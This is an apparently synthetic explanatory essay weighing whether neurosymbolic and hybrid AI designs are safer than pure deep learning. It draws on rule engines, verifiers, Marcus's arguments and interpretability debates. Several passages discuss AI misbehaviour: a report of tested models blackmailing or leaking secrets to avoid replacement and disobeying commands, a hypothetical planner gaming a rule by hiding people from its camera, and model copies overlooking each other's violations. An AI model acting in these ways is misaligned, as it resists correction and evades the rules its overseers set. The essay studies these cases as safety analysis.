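# Would neurosymbolic and hybrid AI be safer than pure deep learning?

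## What are neurosymbolic and hybrid AI systems?

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic systems, which draw conclusions from written facts and rules. Hybrid AI is a broader category that includes any design combining learned parts with parts that engineers have specified separately. Most recent progress in AI has instead come from training one large network to carry out a whole task. Some researchers expect the combined designs to be safer than such networks, while others expect no difference or more danger. Much of the disagreement is about how the parts work, how engineers connect them, and what each side means by "safer".

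### Networks and rules

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. It takes an input, such as a camera image, as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sums, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The next layer repeats the operation on the results. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. The training algorithm measures the gap between the actual and desired output as a single number, called the loss. It calculates how much each weight contributed to the loss and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After very many such steps, the network may perform well. However, what it has learned is spread across its weights, so an engineer who inspects them won't find an entry for "doorway" or "person".

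An end-to-end neural network learns the entire path from input to output, with no hand-written steps in between. In driving, such a network takes in raw pixels and outputs steering commands (Waymo, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). *Monolithic versus compound AI systems in LLMs and autonomous driving*, by Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, quotes Tesla's description of its system as "from photons to driving control decisions".

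A symbolic system draws conclusions from statements. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) uses the textbook example of a burglar alarm. The rules are that a burglary sets off the alarm, that an earthquake sets off the alarm, and that anyone who hears the alarm makes a phone call. Given that there is a burglary and that Mary hears the alarm, the program derives "alarm" from the first rule and "Mary calls" from the third. This process is called inference, and the program can print the derivations as the reason for its conclusion. The facts can also have probabilities. If a burglary has probability 0.1, an earthquake 0.2, and Mary hears an alarm half the time, then she calls with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14.

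The weakness of such systems is that somebody has to supply the facts. A black-and-white picture of only 16 by 16 pixels can take 2^256 different forms, and nobody can write rules that pick out the ones showing a burglar. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) therefore think that a purely expert-written approach is unlikely to succeed on such data unless neural networks do most of the processing.

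### A robot at a door

Suppose a hospital delivery robot uses a neural network to process its camera images and output "person present" or "no person present". A written rule forbids the robot to enter a room with a person in it. "Person present" is a concept, meaning an intermediate variable that the learned part of the system passes to the symbolic part. The rule operates only on the concept, not on the image, so an error in the concept directly affects the robot's behaviour.

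In practice the network outputs a probability, and *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) gives a general formula for combining probabilities with rules. The formula gives each possible state of the world a value according to whether it satisfies the rule, multiplies that value by the network's degree of belief in the state, and adds up the results (or integrates them, for continuous quantities). Suppose that the robot may enter only if the door is open and no person is present, and that the network assigns a probability of 0.95 to an open door and 0.10 to a person being present. Only one of the four possible states, "open and empty", satisfies the rule. If the two estimates are independent, the probability of that state is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The rule doesn't specify whether 0.855 is high enough, so an engineer has to choose a threshold, and the safety of the people in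 the rooms depends on that choice as well as on the rule.

### Four ways of joining them

The robot as described feeds the output of learned perception into a rule engine. DeepProbLog, a programming language built by Manhaeve and colleagues, can connect the two so tightly that the network learns through the rules. In one experiment, the program contains a single rule, which defines the sum of two pictures as the sum of the digits they show, and a network has to identify the digits. The training examples are pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their total, so pictures of a 3 and a 5 carry the label 8. The rule engine computes the probability of the correct total from the network's outputs. Because this calculation uses additions and multiplications, the training algorithm can trace the error back through the rule to the network's weights. The network learns to recognise single digits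 as a result, and the program extends to numbers of several digits without further training.

Engineers can also use the rules only during training. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, wrote 243 logical requirements for labelling road scenes, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Six leading video-recognition networks of the time, trained without the requirements, broke at least one in more than 90% of their predictions. The researchers then added a penalty for violations to the loss. This makes violations less likely but does not prevent them all, so they also tried correcting the labels after the network had produced them, which guarantees compliance. The best model used both methods and scored 31.81 on a standard 100-point measure of detection accuracy, against 30.78 for the same network without the rules. Labels that meet every requirement can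 still be wrong. The requirements exclude nearly all of the roughly two trillion possible combinations of labels, but they permit almost five million, most of which are wrong for any given scene.

*(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, the report of a 2025 research seminar by Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues, illustrates the difference between a penalty and a correction with a self-driving car that must decide whether to stop. A constraint in the loss makes the car more likely to comply, while a final reasoning layer can guarantee that it does. Similarly, a hospital robot trained with a penalty for entering occupied rooms would learn a tendency to avoid them, but it would contain no rule to apply when it acts.

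In another arrangement, the neural model calls a symbolic tool. Belle and Marcus give the example of linking ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model (a neural network trained to continue text), to Wolfram Alpha, a program that computes answers from structured data. ChatGPT alone may give a wrong distance between Chicago and Tokyo, but the link turns the question into a formal lookup. The lookup is dependable, but the model may fail to make it. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that reliability also depends on which tool the model selects and how it uses the result, and that both are often brittle. A robot controlled by a language model might drive into an occupied room without consulting the database that lists which rooms are occupied.

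A symbolic checker reverses that order of authority, since the neural model only proposes and the checker accepts or rejects. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. Its network suggests proof steps in Lean, a formal language in which a conventional program can check every step and reject invalid proofs. AlphaProof's performance on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad merited a silver medal, according to Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025). Chiatti and colleagues stress that the resulting transparency is one-sided, because anyone can check the proof but AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposed a particular intermediate result. *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) also notes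 that trained people had translated the Olympiad problems into formal language beforehand. Lean could confirm that a proof matched the formal statement, but whether that statement matched the original question depended on the translators. A shield, which is a checker that blocks the robot's forbidden movements, has the same limitation, because it can only be as good as the "person present" signal it receives.

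Other researchers have drawn up longer lists. The computer scientist Henry Kautz distinguishes six types, which *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises. One of them covers AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in which a symbolic search uses a neural network to suggest promising moves. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) lists thirteen ways of coupling language models with rules and groups several of them by which component controls the other. For judging safety, knowing which component is in control is more useful than knowing how many symbols a system contains.

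### Hybrids without logic

The separate parts of a hybrid system need not be symbolic. The robot's designers could replace the rule engine with three components: a learned world model that predicts the result of each possible movement, a planner that searches for the movements with the best predicted results, and a written objective that heavily penalizes coming near a person. The world model and planner may be entirely neural. The system would still be a hybrid, because its designers can inspect, test and replace each part separately, and because they wrote down the objective instead of leaving it to emerge from training. The deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun advocates this kind of architecture.

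Waymo's driverless taxis are plainly hybrids, though they would be hard to classify under a definition that requires logical rules. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose parts exchange learned numerical codes and which the company can train end to end, as it could a pure neural network. The model also produces explicit representations of objects and road layout, and a separate onboard layer uses such structure to validate each path before the car follows it. In a later account, Waymo calls this validator "AI-based", although the limits it enforces come from physics and traffic law.

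Usage of "hybrid" and "neurosymbolic" varies. Marcus treats them as near-synonyms, whereas *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) contrasts them and reserves "neurosymbolic" for tight coupling within a single architecture.

### The strict and the loose definition

The larger disagreement over terms is about "neurosymbolic" itself. Under the strict definition, a system is neurosymbolic only if it uses symbols with defined semantics directly in learning or inference. De Smet and De Raedt call this the "original and stricter interpretation" and report that it dominates the field's journal and conference. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, applies this definition to research up to mid-2026. It treats document retrieval and tool calling as "adjacent context" unless the model produces a formal output, such as a query or a program,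 that an explicit procedure then executes or checks.

The loose definition includes any neural model that uses conventional code. Chiatti and colleagues come close to it when they write that the symbolic component can be "any computer program", and they extend their analysis to the "glue code" around learned components in ordinary industrial software. By this definition, coding agents are already neurosymbolic, because they are language models that write and run programs inside a conventional harness. Belle and Marcus ask whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver, but leave the question open.

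The choice of definition determines what counts as evidence. Under the loose definition, most leading AI products are neurosymbolic, so their successes count for the approach and their failures against it, but hardly any "pure" deep learning remains for comparison. The strict definition distinguishes the two approaches clearly, but leaves only research prototypes and a few specialised systems as evidence. Combining the successes of loosely defined systems with the guarantees of strictly defined ones does not make a case for either class.

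The same ambiguity leads opponents to argue about different things. Marcus quotes LeCun as "very skeptical" of neurosymbolic approaches because logic is discrete and gradient-based learning cannot pass through it, and offers AlphaProof as a refutation. But LeCun objects to training through logic, and AlphaProof does little to answer that objection. Its network can learn by trial and reward from a checker like Lean, which only has to mark each proof valid or invalid, so no gradient has to pass through the checker. DeepProbLog is a better counterexample because it replaces true and false with probabilities and passes the gradient through the rules, although on tasks far smaller than those of a modern language model.

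### What "safer" means

People also use "safer" in three senses. A system may make fewer errors, for example if the robot enters fewer occupied rooms by mistake. It may resist misuse, such as a thief ordering it to carry medicines out of the building. Or it may stay under human control, accepting correction and shutdown and not working around its limits. A planner rewarded only for deliveries could work around a limit by choosing a route where the camera faces the ceiling, so that the system never registers "person present" and the rule never applies. A system can become safer in one sense without becoming safer in another. A better camera network reduces mistakes but doesn't stop the thief, and a plain text file that lets a supervisor correct a rule easily also lets an intruder delete it.

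Advocates usually argue for these outcomes by making three claims about the design. They say the system is understandable, meaning a person can find out why it acted; verifiable, meaning someone can prove it meets a specification; and controllable, meaning people can change what it does and get the change they intended. Each claim needs its own evidence, and so does the step from the claim to a safer outcome. For example, AlphaProof's results are verifiable although its choices are opaque. Mättas and colleagues also warn that guarantees hold for particular properties under particular assumptions and are "not global safety claims".

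A fair comparison needs two systems of equal ability on the same task. Otherwise one system can look safer only because it does less, like a robot that never leaves its charging station. Mobileye, which makes driving technology, gives the example of a residential street lined with parked vehicles, where the "safest" car would crawl in case a child on a fast electric bike shot out, and would block the traffic behind it. Any rule that forbids actions can make a system safer by making it less useful, and a study that reports only accidents won't show the lost usefulness.

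A fair comparison also gives both systems the same knowledge. When Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network on adding digits, their program was given the definition of addition, while the network had to learn the 19 possible totals from examples. Such a test shows the value of supplying correct knowledge but can't separate it from the value of the architecture. This imbalance is easier to remove with language models, because a developer can put the same rules in the model's instructions. Handschuh and colleagues, who build rule-based hybrids, found that the language model alone matched or beat the combined system on some tasks, and the first question in their guide for designers is whether the task needs a hybrid at all.

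## Who says they would be safer, and why?

Most researchers who expect hybrid systems to be safer are worried about wrong, unfair or unaccountable decisions. Fewer are worried about losing control of AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of pure deep learning, argues from that concern most directly.

### Finding the fault

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The algorithm is not given applicants' race, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. In a test with ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. If it is instead a decision tree (a series of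 explicit tests) or a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them), an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or used to live in poor areas.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that an algorithm that takes over a social function should meet the same requirements as the people who used to perform it, including being open to inspection. Because only some learning methods produce models a programmer can inspect, they conclude that developers should aim for transparency as well as power. They are concerned about discrimination that nobody can trace. They list resistance to manipulation as a separate requirement, so they are not claiming that a transparent model is harder to fool.

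This is an argument for readable models, and only indirectly for hybrids. Decision trees and Bayesian networks can also learn from data, and if a hybrid used a neural network to score applicants and a written rule to set the cut-off, the auditor still couldn't see the reasons for the scores. Readable models may also be less accurate. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, warns that many of the most powerful methods are among the least transparent, and that rule systems and decision trees usually predict less well.

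Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss loss of control separately, and being able to read a program helps much less with that problem. Their example is Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, because a program limited to moves they had thought of could not have played better than they did. They could only be confident that its moves would tend towards winning positions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that engineers of a general AI would likewise have to verify "what the system is trying to do", because they could not check its behaviour in every situation.

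They do suggest that Bayesian AI, which builds on probability theory and the maximisation of expected utility, would keep its goals more predictably while rewriting its own code than evolutionary programming and genetic algorithms would. They call this suggestion controversial, and they don't compare Bayesian AI with neural networks. Stable goals can also be bad ones. They point out that if Archimedes had built a lasting AI with the moral code of ancient Greece, it would have gone on accepting slavery.

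### Putting knowledge in

Marcus made a different case in a podcast interview, Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021). He said that deep-learning researchers want their systems to learn everything from raw data, which means "there are no values built in" and no built-in understanding of the world. Such a system repeats whatever its data contain, including abuse. It also has no inner representation that a programmer can search, as a database can be searched for every entry with a given postcode, so nobody could tell GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, to discard every answer that encourages suicide. In a test Marcus described, a user asked GPT-3 whether killing themselves was a good idea, and the model replied that it thought they should. He concluded that the architecture was wrong for the problem and that patches would not fix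 it.

Part of this is out of date, since people now routinely instruct language models in plain words. The mechanism Marcus described still matters, because an instruction to a chatbot becomes part of the network's input and makes some answers less likely, whereas a database filter removes every matching entry. But a filter for answers that encourage suicide would probably need a neural network to recognise them, just as the hospital robot's rule needs one to recognise people, so it could not give the guarantee he wanted.

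In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) list sixteen capabilities that they say a general AI needs before people can trust it where errors have serious consequences. The first is explanation. If a user keeps asking why, the system should trace its answer back to basic facts and give the source of each. Several others are forms of reasoning, such as deduction, analogy and inference to the best explanation. The system should also recognize that "every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" differ in logical form, keep track of who believes what, and retract its conclusions when new facts require it. It needs broad knowledge, adequate speed, a realistic idea of what it does not know, and ethical principles that everyone it affects can inspect.

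"Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI", a 2023 paper by Doug Lenat and Gary Marcus, lists sixteen requirements for a trustworthy AI. It argues that language models learn to produce plausible text and struggle with most of these requirements. Cyc, a symbolic system that Lenat and his colleagues had been building for four decades, meets many of them but lags behind chatbots in breadth, conversation and speed. The paper concludes that a trustworthy general AI will have to combine the two approaches.

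Cyc consists of tens of millions of hand-written statements, nearly all of them rules of thumb, and programs that reason over them. Lenat and Marcus give the example of working out whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The rules include that daughters are children, people love their children, a first step is an achievement, a loved one's achievement makes people happy, and happy people smile. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. It then concludes that the person is smiling, and the chain of steps serves as the explanation.

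Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument, not a proof, because most but not all people love their children. They acknowledge that a long chain of such rules can lead to an error even when the logic is sound. If ten independent rules each hold 95% of the time, all ten hold only about 60% of the time. Cyc was also expensive and slow. It took 2,000 person-years to build and relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs. Its general theorem prover timed out on over a million queries in a row before the team switched it off.

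In the proposed partnership, Cyc would check a language model's claims, generate common-sense statements to train it on, filter falsehoods out of its training text, and supply reasons and sources for its answers. The language model would translate English into Cyc's formal language. GPT-3 tried one such translation, of a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, and produced a formula that looked nearly right at first glance but represented the date as touching the object.

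The closest thing to a trial was a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Cyc took statistical links between mutations and diseases and looked for a causal chain that could explain each one. Some chains predicted further signs, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could look for in the patient data. Cyc was explaining facts about patients. If it found a justification for a chatbot's answer, that would show why the answer might be true, but not why the chatbot gave it. This could reduce errors and help an auditor, which is what Lenat and Marcus want. None of their sixteen requirements deals with shutdown or with a system that resists correction.

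### Questioning a network in logic

Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist at City St George's, University of London, wants to extract knowledge from trained networks as well as put it in. In *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024) argue that people can align a network with their values only if they can find out what it has learned and then change it. They propose formal logic as the "lingua franca" between people and networks because they consider natural language too ambiguous. Logical statements have a precise meaning, and a program can measure how far a network satisfies them.

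They demonstrated the method on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. For concepts such as "striped" and "horse-like", they collected 150 example images and 150 counterexamples, and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to detect the concept from activity inside the network. They could then query the network with statements. "Anything horse-like and striped is a zebra" scored 0.98 out of 1 across 3,000 images. The network also labelled a quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat, as a zebra. The researchers added a rule that a striped, horse-like animal that is not black and white is not a zebra. After five rounds of retraining, the network's score on that rule rose from 0.09 to 0.94, and the network stopped classifying the quagga as a zebra.

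This was a real correction, but it covered only one category, and a rule applied only in training can't guarantee that the network will follow it. The paper's other evidence is about fairness. When researchers added logical constraints to the training of networks that predicted income, credit risk and reoffending, the networks met fairness measures without losing accuracy.

d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, turns the method into a repeating cycle: extract rules from a partly trained network, reason about them, train the network on the results, and start again. Suppose an extracted rule says that activity in one group of neurons leads to activity in another. An expert can then ask what is the smallest change to the first group that would make activity in the second unlikely.

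D'Avila Garcez also argues that reasoning with extracted rules stops errors from accumulating as they do in a network's long calculations. This is true of errors in applying the rules, but the rules only approximate the network. A program that applies an inaccurate rule exactly will still give wrong answers about the network. His method is least developed for large language models, the systems that cause the most concern. He concedes that extraction from them is "a daunting task, if not impossible", and suggests extracting knowledge from small parts of a network during training instead.

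In *AI beyond ChatGPT*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) takes a broad view of safety but is mostly concerned with everyday reliability. He names fairness, reliability, safety and energy efficiency as the problems to solve, and wants neurosymbolic methods to form part of a wider system of audits and accountability. He comes closest to discussing loss of control when he warns that language models that run their own code and learn from the results could seriously endanger computer systems worldwide. The danger he describes there is the unintended effects of code that has no formal semantics, and he does not discuss systems that work against their operators.

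### Marcus's argument from rules

Marcus had earlier complained that nobody could instruct a language model, and by 2025 he was complaining that the models broke their instructions. *LLMs* (Marcus, 2025) quotes tests by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In some cases, models from every developer tested resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals, and they "often disobeyed direct commands". Marcus's preferred remedy is to build alternatives that are more transparent and "more amenable to human instruction". He is clearly concerned here with control as well as accuracy.

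Eight days later, on 30 June, Marcus (2025), in *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?*, condensed his case into a few lines on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Alignment, meaning that an AI acts as people intend, is hopeless without the capacity to follow rules. A system that cannot keep to the rules of chess cannot keep to Asimov's Laws, the fictional laws that forbid robots to harm people, or to any better alternative.
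2. Language models cannot reliably follow rules.
3. A system that cannot follow such rules should not run the world's armed forces or infrastructure.
4. Society should therefore perhaps pause the widespread use of generative AI in safety-critical areas until it follows rules much more reliably.

Several commenters noticed that this is an argument for pausing deployment, not development. One thought it implied that developers should carry on until the models could follow rules. It also supports hybrids only if symbolic components would follow the rules that networks break. Marcus argues for this premise in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* by pointing out that a conventional program easily solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that the language models of the time failed to solve. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had solved it with a program in 1957.

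### Chess and the Tower of Hanoi in 2026

Marcus's main evidence for his second premise was that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, struggled to follow the rules of chess even though it could state them, and that leading models failed at the Tower of Hanoi. Models have improved on both tasks since then.

The most recent chess figures come from *ChessBench* (2026), an analysis of a public leaderboard. The chatbot Claude wrote the analysis in July 2026, so the figures deserve some caution. The leaderboard multiplies the share of a model's moves that are legal by the share of its games with no illegal move. On this measure o3 scores 0.716 and the best model, GPT-5.4, scores 0.915, so at most 8.5% of GPT-5.4's games include an illegal move. The later GPT-5.5 scores lower, at 0.890. The top five include no version of GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so the newest models may do better.

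Help from conventional software makes a large difference. When Claude Opus received a list of the legal moves, its share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73%. Some of its failures may have been formatting errors rather than mistakes about the rules. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers were not well-formed moves, compared with 0.07% for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. A few lines of code could also prevent illegal moves altogether by rejecting any move that is not on the list. On the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, models can call up the board before they move. Most models in 2024 could barely compete with an opponent that chose legal moves at random, partly because the models invented illegal moves. According to the leaderboard's organisers, the better reasoning models of 2025 "nailed" both the instructions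 and the chess.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so seven discs take 127 and eight take 255. In the 2025 Apple study that Marcus cites, Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc puzzle. Giving the models the algorithm did not help.

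Some critics attributed the collapse to limits on the length of the models' answers, an objection that *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) discusses and Marcus rejects. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers another explanation. When models were tested on the opening moves of a ten-disc puzzle with scrambled labels, their accuracy fell as it would if small random errors were adding up. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.999 would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven discs, 60% with nine, and less than 2% with twelve. An abrupt collapse like this does not show that the model has failed to grasp the rule.

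Unaided models still had a limit in April 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers this puzzle and eight other kinds, and describes a sharp collapse in performance once a solution becomes too long, in models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. Systems built around a model can go much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents MAKER, a system based on language models that solved a version of the puzzle requiring just over a million moves. A model that can run code can more easily write the standard short program. A reader of Marcus's article reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, produced a correct eight-disc solution and the code for it.

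D20 Bench's *Independent Analysis of AI Game Masters* reports a small test of late-2026 models on a different task. The models run a fantasy role-playing game on top of a conventional rules engine. The headline score combines the share of adventures they finish cleanly with the share of rulings they get right. It ranges from 69 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 95 for Grok 4.7.

Marcus's second premise probably still holds for models working alone, if "reliably" means the near-certainty that a safety rule requires. The premise is much weaker than it was in mid-2025, and on his two examples it largely fails for models with suitable tools. Those models are hybrids under the loose definition, so the results support his view that symbolic parts help. They also weaken his case against products built on language models, many of which now include symbolic parts.

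### Being able to follow a rule and being disposed to

Marcus's first premise is that alignment is impossible without the ability to follow rules. A future model that never made an illegal move would meet that condition, but the premise doesn't imply that the ability is enough. In the comments on *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?*, one reader was more worried about a system that can follow rules "but is not intrinsically motivated to follow our moral rules". The hospital robot might have the rule about occupied rooms, recognise people perfectly, and still go in because its training had rewarded fast deliveries. It would have the ability to follow the rule but not the disposition, a tendency to follow it even when breaking it would earn more reward.

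Models fail from lack of ability in different circumstances than they fail from bad disposition. A model gains nothing from an illegal chess move, and errors in the Tower of Hanoi become more likely as the task gets longer. In the Anthropic tests, models misbehaved when obeying would have meant giving up their goals. Marcus explains the failures he collects in the same way as the chess errors, saying that Claude "doesn't really understand its instructions, and it can't keep to them". But poor understanding would not by itself explain why disobedience depended on what the model stood to lose. Better chess scores are therefore weak evidence that a model will accept being replaced, and a more capable model with the wrong disposition could do more harm.

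A symbolic component has no such conflict, because a rule engine applies its rule whenever the condition is met. But the learned parts around it keep whatever dispositions they acquired in training, and they supply the concepts and proposals the engine works on. One commenter suggested software that forces a model to choose from a fixed set of valid answers. This rules out forbidden answers but does not make the model choose well among the permitted ones. LeCun claims that planners with built-in limits would be safe by design. His proposal addresses disposition more directly, because people would write the planner's goals as well as its limits.

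Other commenters replied that people break rules too, and that organisations manage by having them check one another's work. Marcus had already answered a similar point about the Tower of Hanoi by saying that people invented computers to do reliably what people do badly. Cross-checking should catch random slips, but it may be less effective against a tendency to break a particular rule, because copies of the same model could all share that tendency and overlook violations by other copies.

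Even a system that is able and disposed to follow rules is only as safe as those rules. One commenter argued that nobody knows how to write rules that would make a mind, natural or artificial, safe if it followed them. Marcus allows that there could be better laws than Asimov's but does not propose any in the post. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that Asimov would have had no stories if he had shown his laws working well. A written rule that marked down applicants from poor districts would reproduce the bank's discrimination, and a symbolic system would apply that rule without exception.

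## Are systems built from symbols easier to understand?

Advocates of hybrids usually assume that people can read a symbolic system but not a neural network. Much of the debate has taken place on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, where writers often call modern AI systems "giant inscrutable matrices". A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the 175 billion weights of GPT-3 fill many of them. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) writes that Yudkowsky and others have said or strongly implied that developers should therefore look for a more readable kind of AI. Others have replied by questioning whether such a kind exists, at least for systems with broad abilities.

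### What the labels do

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), starts from a textbook causal diagram. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Names such as "rain" and "sprinkler" help a reader understand the diagram, but a program that calculates with it would produce the same results if its variables had random strings for names. The same code could describe a person's sleep, with the season affecting room temperature and exercise, both of which affect sleep, which in turn affects the next day's work. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave a similar warning in 1976, when he criticized AI researchers for giving parts of their programs hopeful names such as "understand".

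Wentworth thinks understanding a model means finding out what its internal quantities correspond to in the world. A fair test would remove a variable's label and ask someone to work out its meaning from its behaviour. Researchers face the same task with a neuron, and he thinks they are no better at one than at the other. The hospital robot's "person present" variable might actually respond to movement, and so miss a patient lying still. Nobody could discover this by reading the rule, and experimenters have trained systems with this kind of mislabelled concept. Wentworth sees an advantage in unlabelled neurons, because people are tempted to think they understand a variable when it has a familiar name.

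Commenters on the essay found two weaknesses in the argument. First, someone who draws a causal diagram by hand decides what each variable means before writing any equations, and an engineer could in principle do the same for a small neural network by choosing a meaning for each neuron and setting the weights to match. On this view the difficulty comes from learning, and a hybrid that learns its concepts has the same difficulty in whichever part learns them. The second weakness concerns the calculation around the variables. Researchers would count it as great progress to discover that a neural network was carrying out probabilistic inference on an enormous diagram, even if they couldn't read the diagram. Engineers who build a system to do such inference know from the start that it works this way.

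Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the essay but found its title too strong because it ignores size. If a probabilistic program solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand. If the program needs a trillion parameters and the network a quadrillion, the program may still be easier to understand in some literal sense, but nobody can understand either. Byrnes suggested "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too" as a more defensible title.

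A commenter who works on probabilistic programming replied with examples of large symbolic models that people can use and modify. They included the Unity game engine, which simulates physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates light, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. No single person may understand all of Unity, but its parts have documented functions, and a programmer can find the one that handles collisions. These examples show that complex systems can be readable, but people wrote these programs about subjects that were already well understood. A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that anyone could automatically attach English labels to the intuitions the physicist Edward Witten uses when he thinks about mathematics. A system with general intelligence would have to learn many such intuitions, whatever its format.

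### Complexity that comes from the world

Byrnes developed this point in 2025, in a comment on an essay by Cole Wyeth. He asked whether a fact such as "tires are usually black" would appear in the source code of a readable general AI. If so, the code would also have to contain everything else the system knows about the world, and would be horribly complicated. If not, the code must define a learning procedure that discovers the colour of tires. That procedure might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and the complexity would still be there in what the system learned.

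1a3orn makes the same case starting from neural networks. Language can describe anything real, possible or impossible, so a model that predicts all human writing as well as GPT-4 does must encode knowledge of nearly everything. 1a3orn predicts "with high confidence" that any such model would be hard to read at first, whatever its internal form. Nobody can test this until a symbolic system predicts text that well. None has come close, which fits 1a3orn's suspicion that general intelligence requires a very large number of simple connected units. 1a3orn considers matrices the easiest to study of the systems of that kind known to be possible. Researchers can copy them, stop them and read every number, whereas a brain's neurons fire at irregular times and the strength of even one connection is hard to measure.

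By 2023 researchers had also had some success in interpreting the matrices. They had found a neuron for Pokémon and another for Catholicism, edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and redirected a maze-solving network by changing a single pattern of internal activity. 1a3orn compares the numbers not yet understood to Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, which must have looked hopeless until Kepler found his laws in them. The comparison is encouraging but proves little, because planets follow a few short laws and, by 1a3orn's own account, the knowledge in a language model has no such short summary.

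### Legg's theorem

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) asks whether an elegant algorithm for intelligence could exist and whether it would be safe. He expects capable systems to become complicated, partly because of a theorem that Shane Legg proved in 2006.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers programs that read an endless sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that computes its predictions. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence with complexity up to n must itself have a complexity greater than n − c, where c is a constant that does not depend on n.

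For any predictor, the proof uses a second program that runs it, reads each prediction and outputs the opposite digit. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. The second program is the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. A predictor 1,000 bits long therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of about 1,000 bits. To learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits, a predictor has to be roughly a million bits long, even with unlimited data and computing time.

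Wyeth interprets this with language models in mind. The algorithm that trains them is fairly simple, but the trained model, which makes the useful predictions, is extremely complicated. He thinks somebody could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He isn't sure that starting from a short algorithm would make it any safer. He calls the essay "intuitive speculation", and the theorem supports less of it than a quick reading suggests.

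The theorem is about predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, including sequences constructed to defeat them. A simple predictor can still learn some sequences far more complex than itself. If a random string of a billion digits repeats for ever, a short program that looks for repetition will eventually predict it perfectly. Legg also proved that one short program can learn any sequence whose nth digit can be computed within 2^n steps, which excludes only sequences that take extraordinarily long to compute. This program runs all short programs and follows one that has matched the data so far, which would take far too long in practice. Only sequences beyond the 2^n limit force a predictor to be complex, and Legg does not argue that text or traffic is among them. He does note that a version of the theorem holds when the measure of complexity takes computing time into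 account, so a predictor with a realistic amount of computing time might still have to be complicated.

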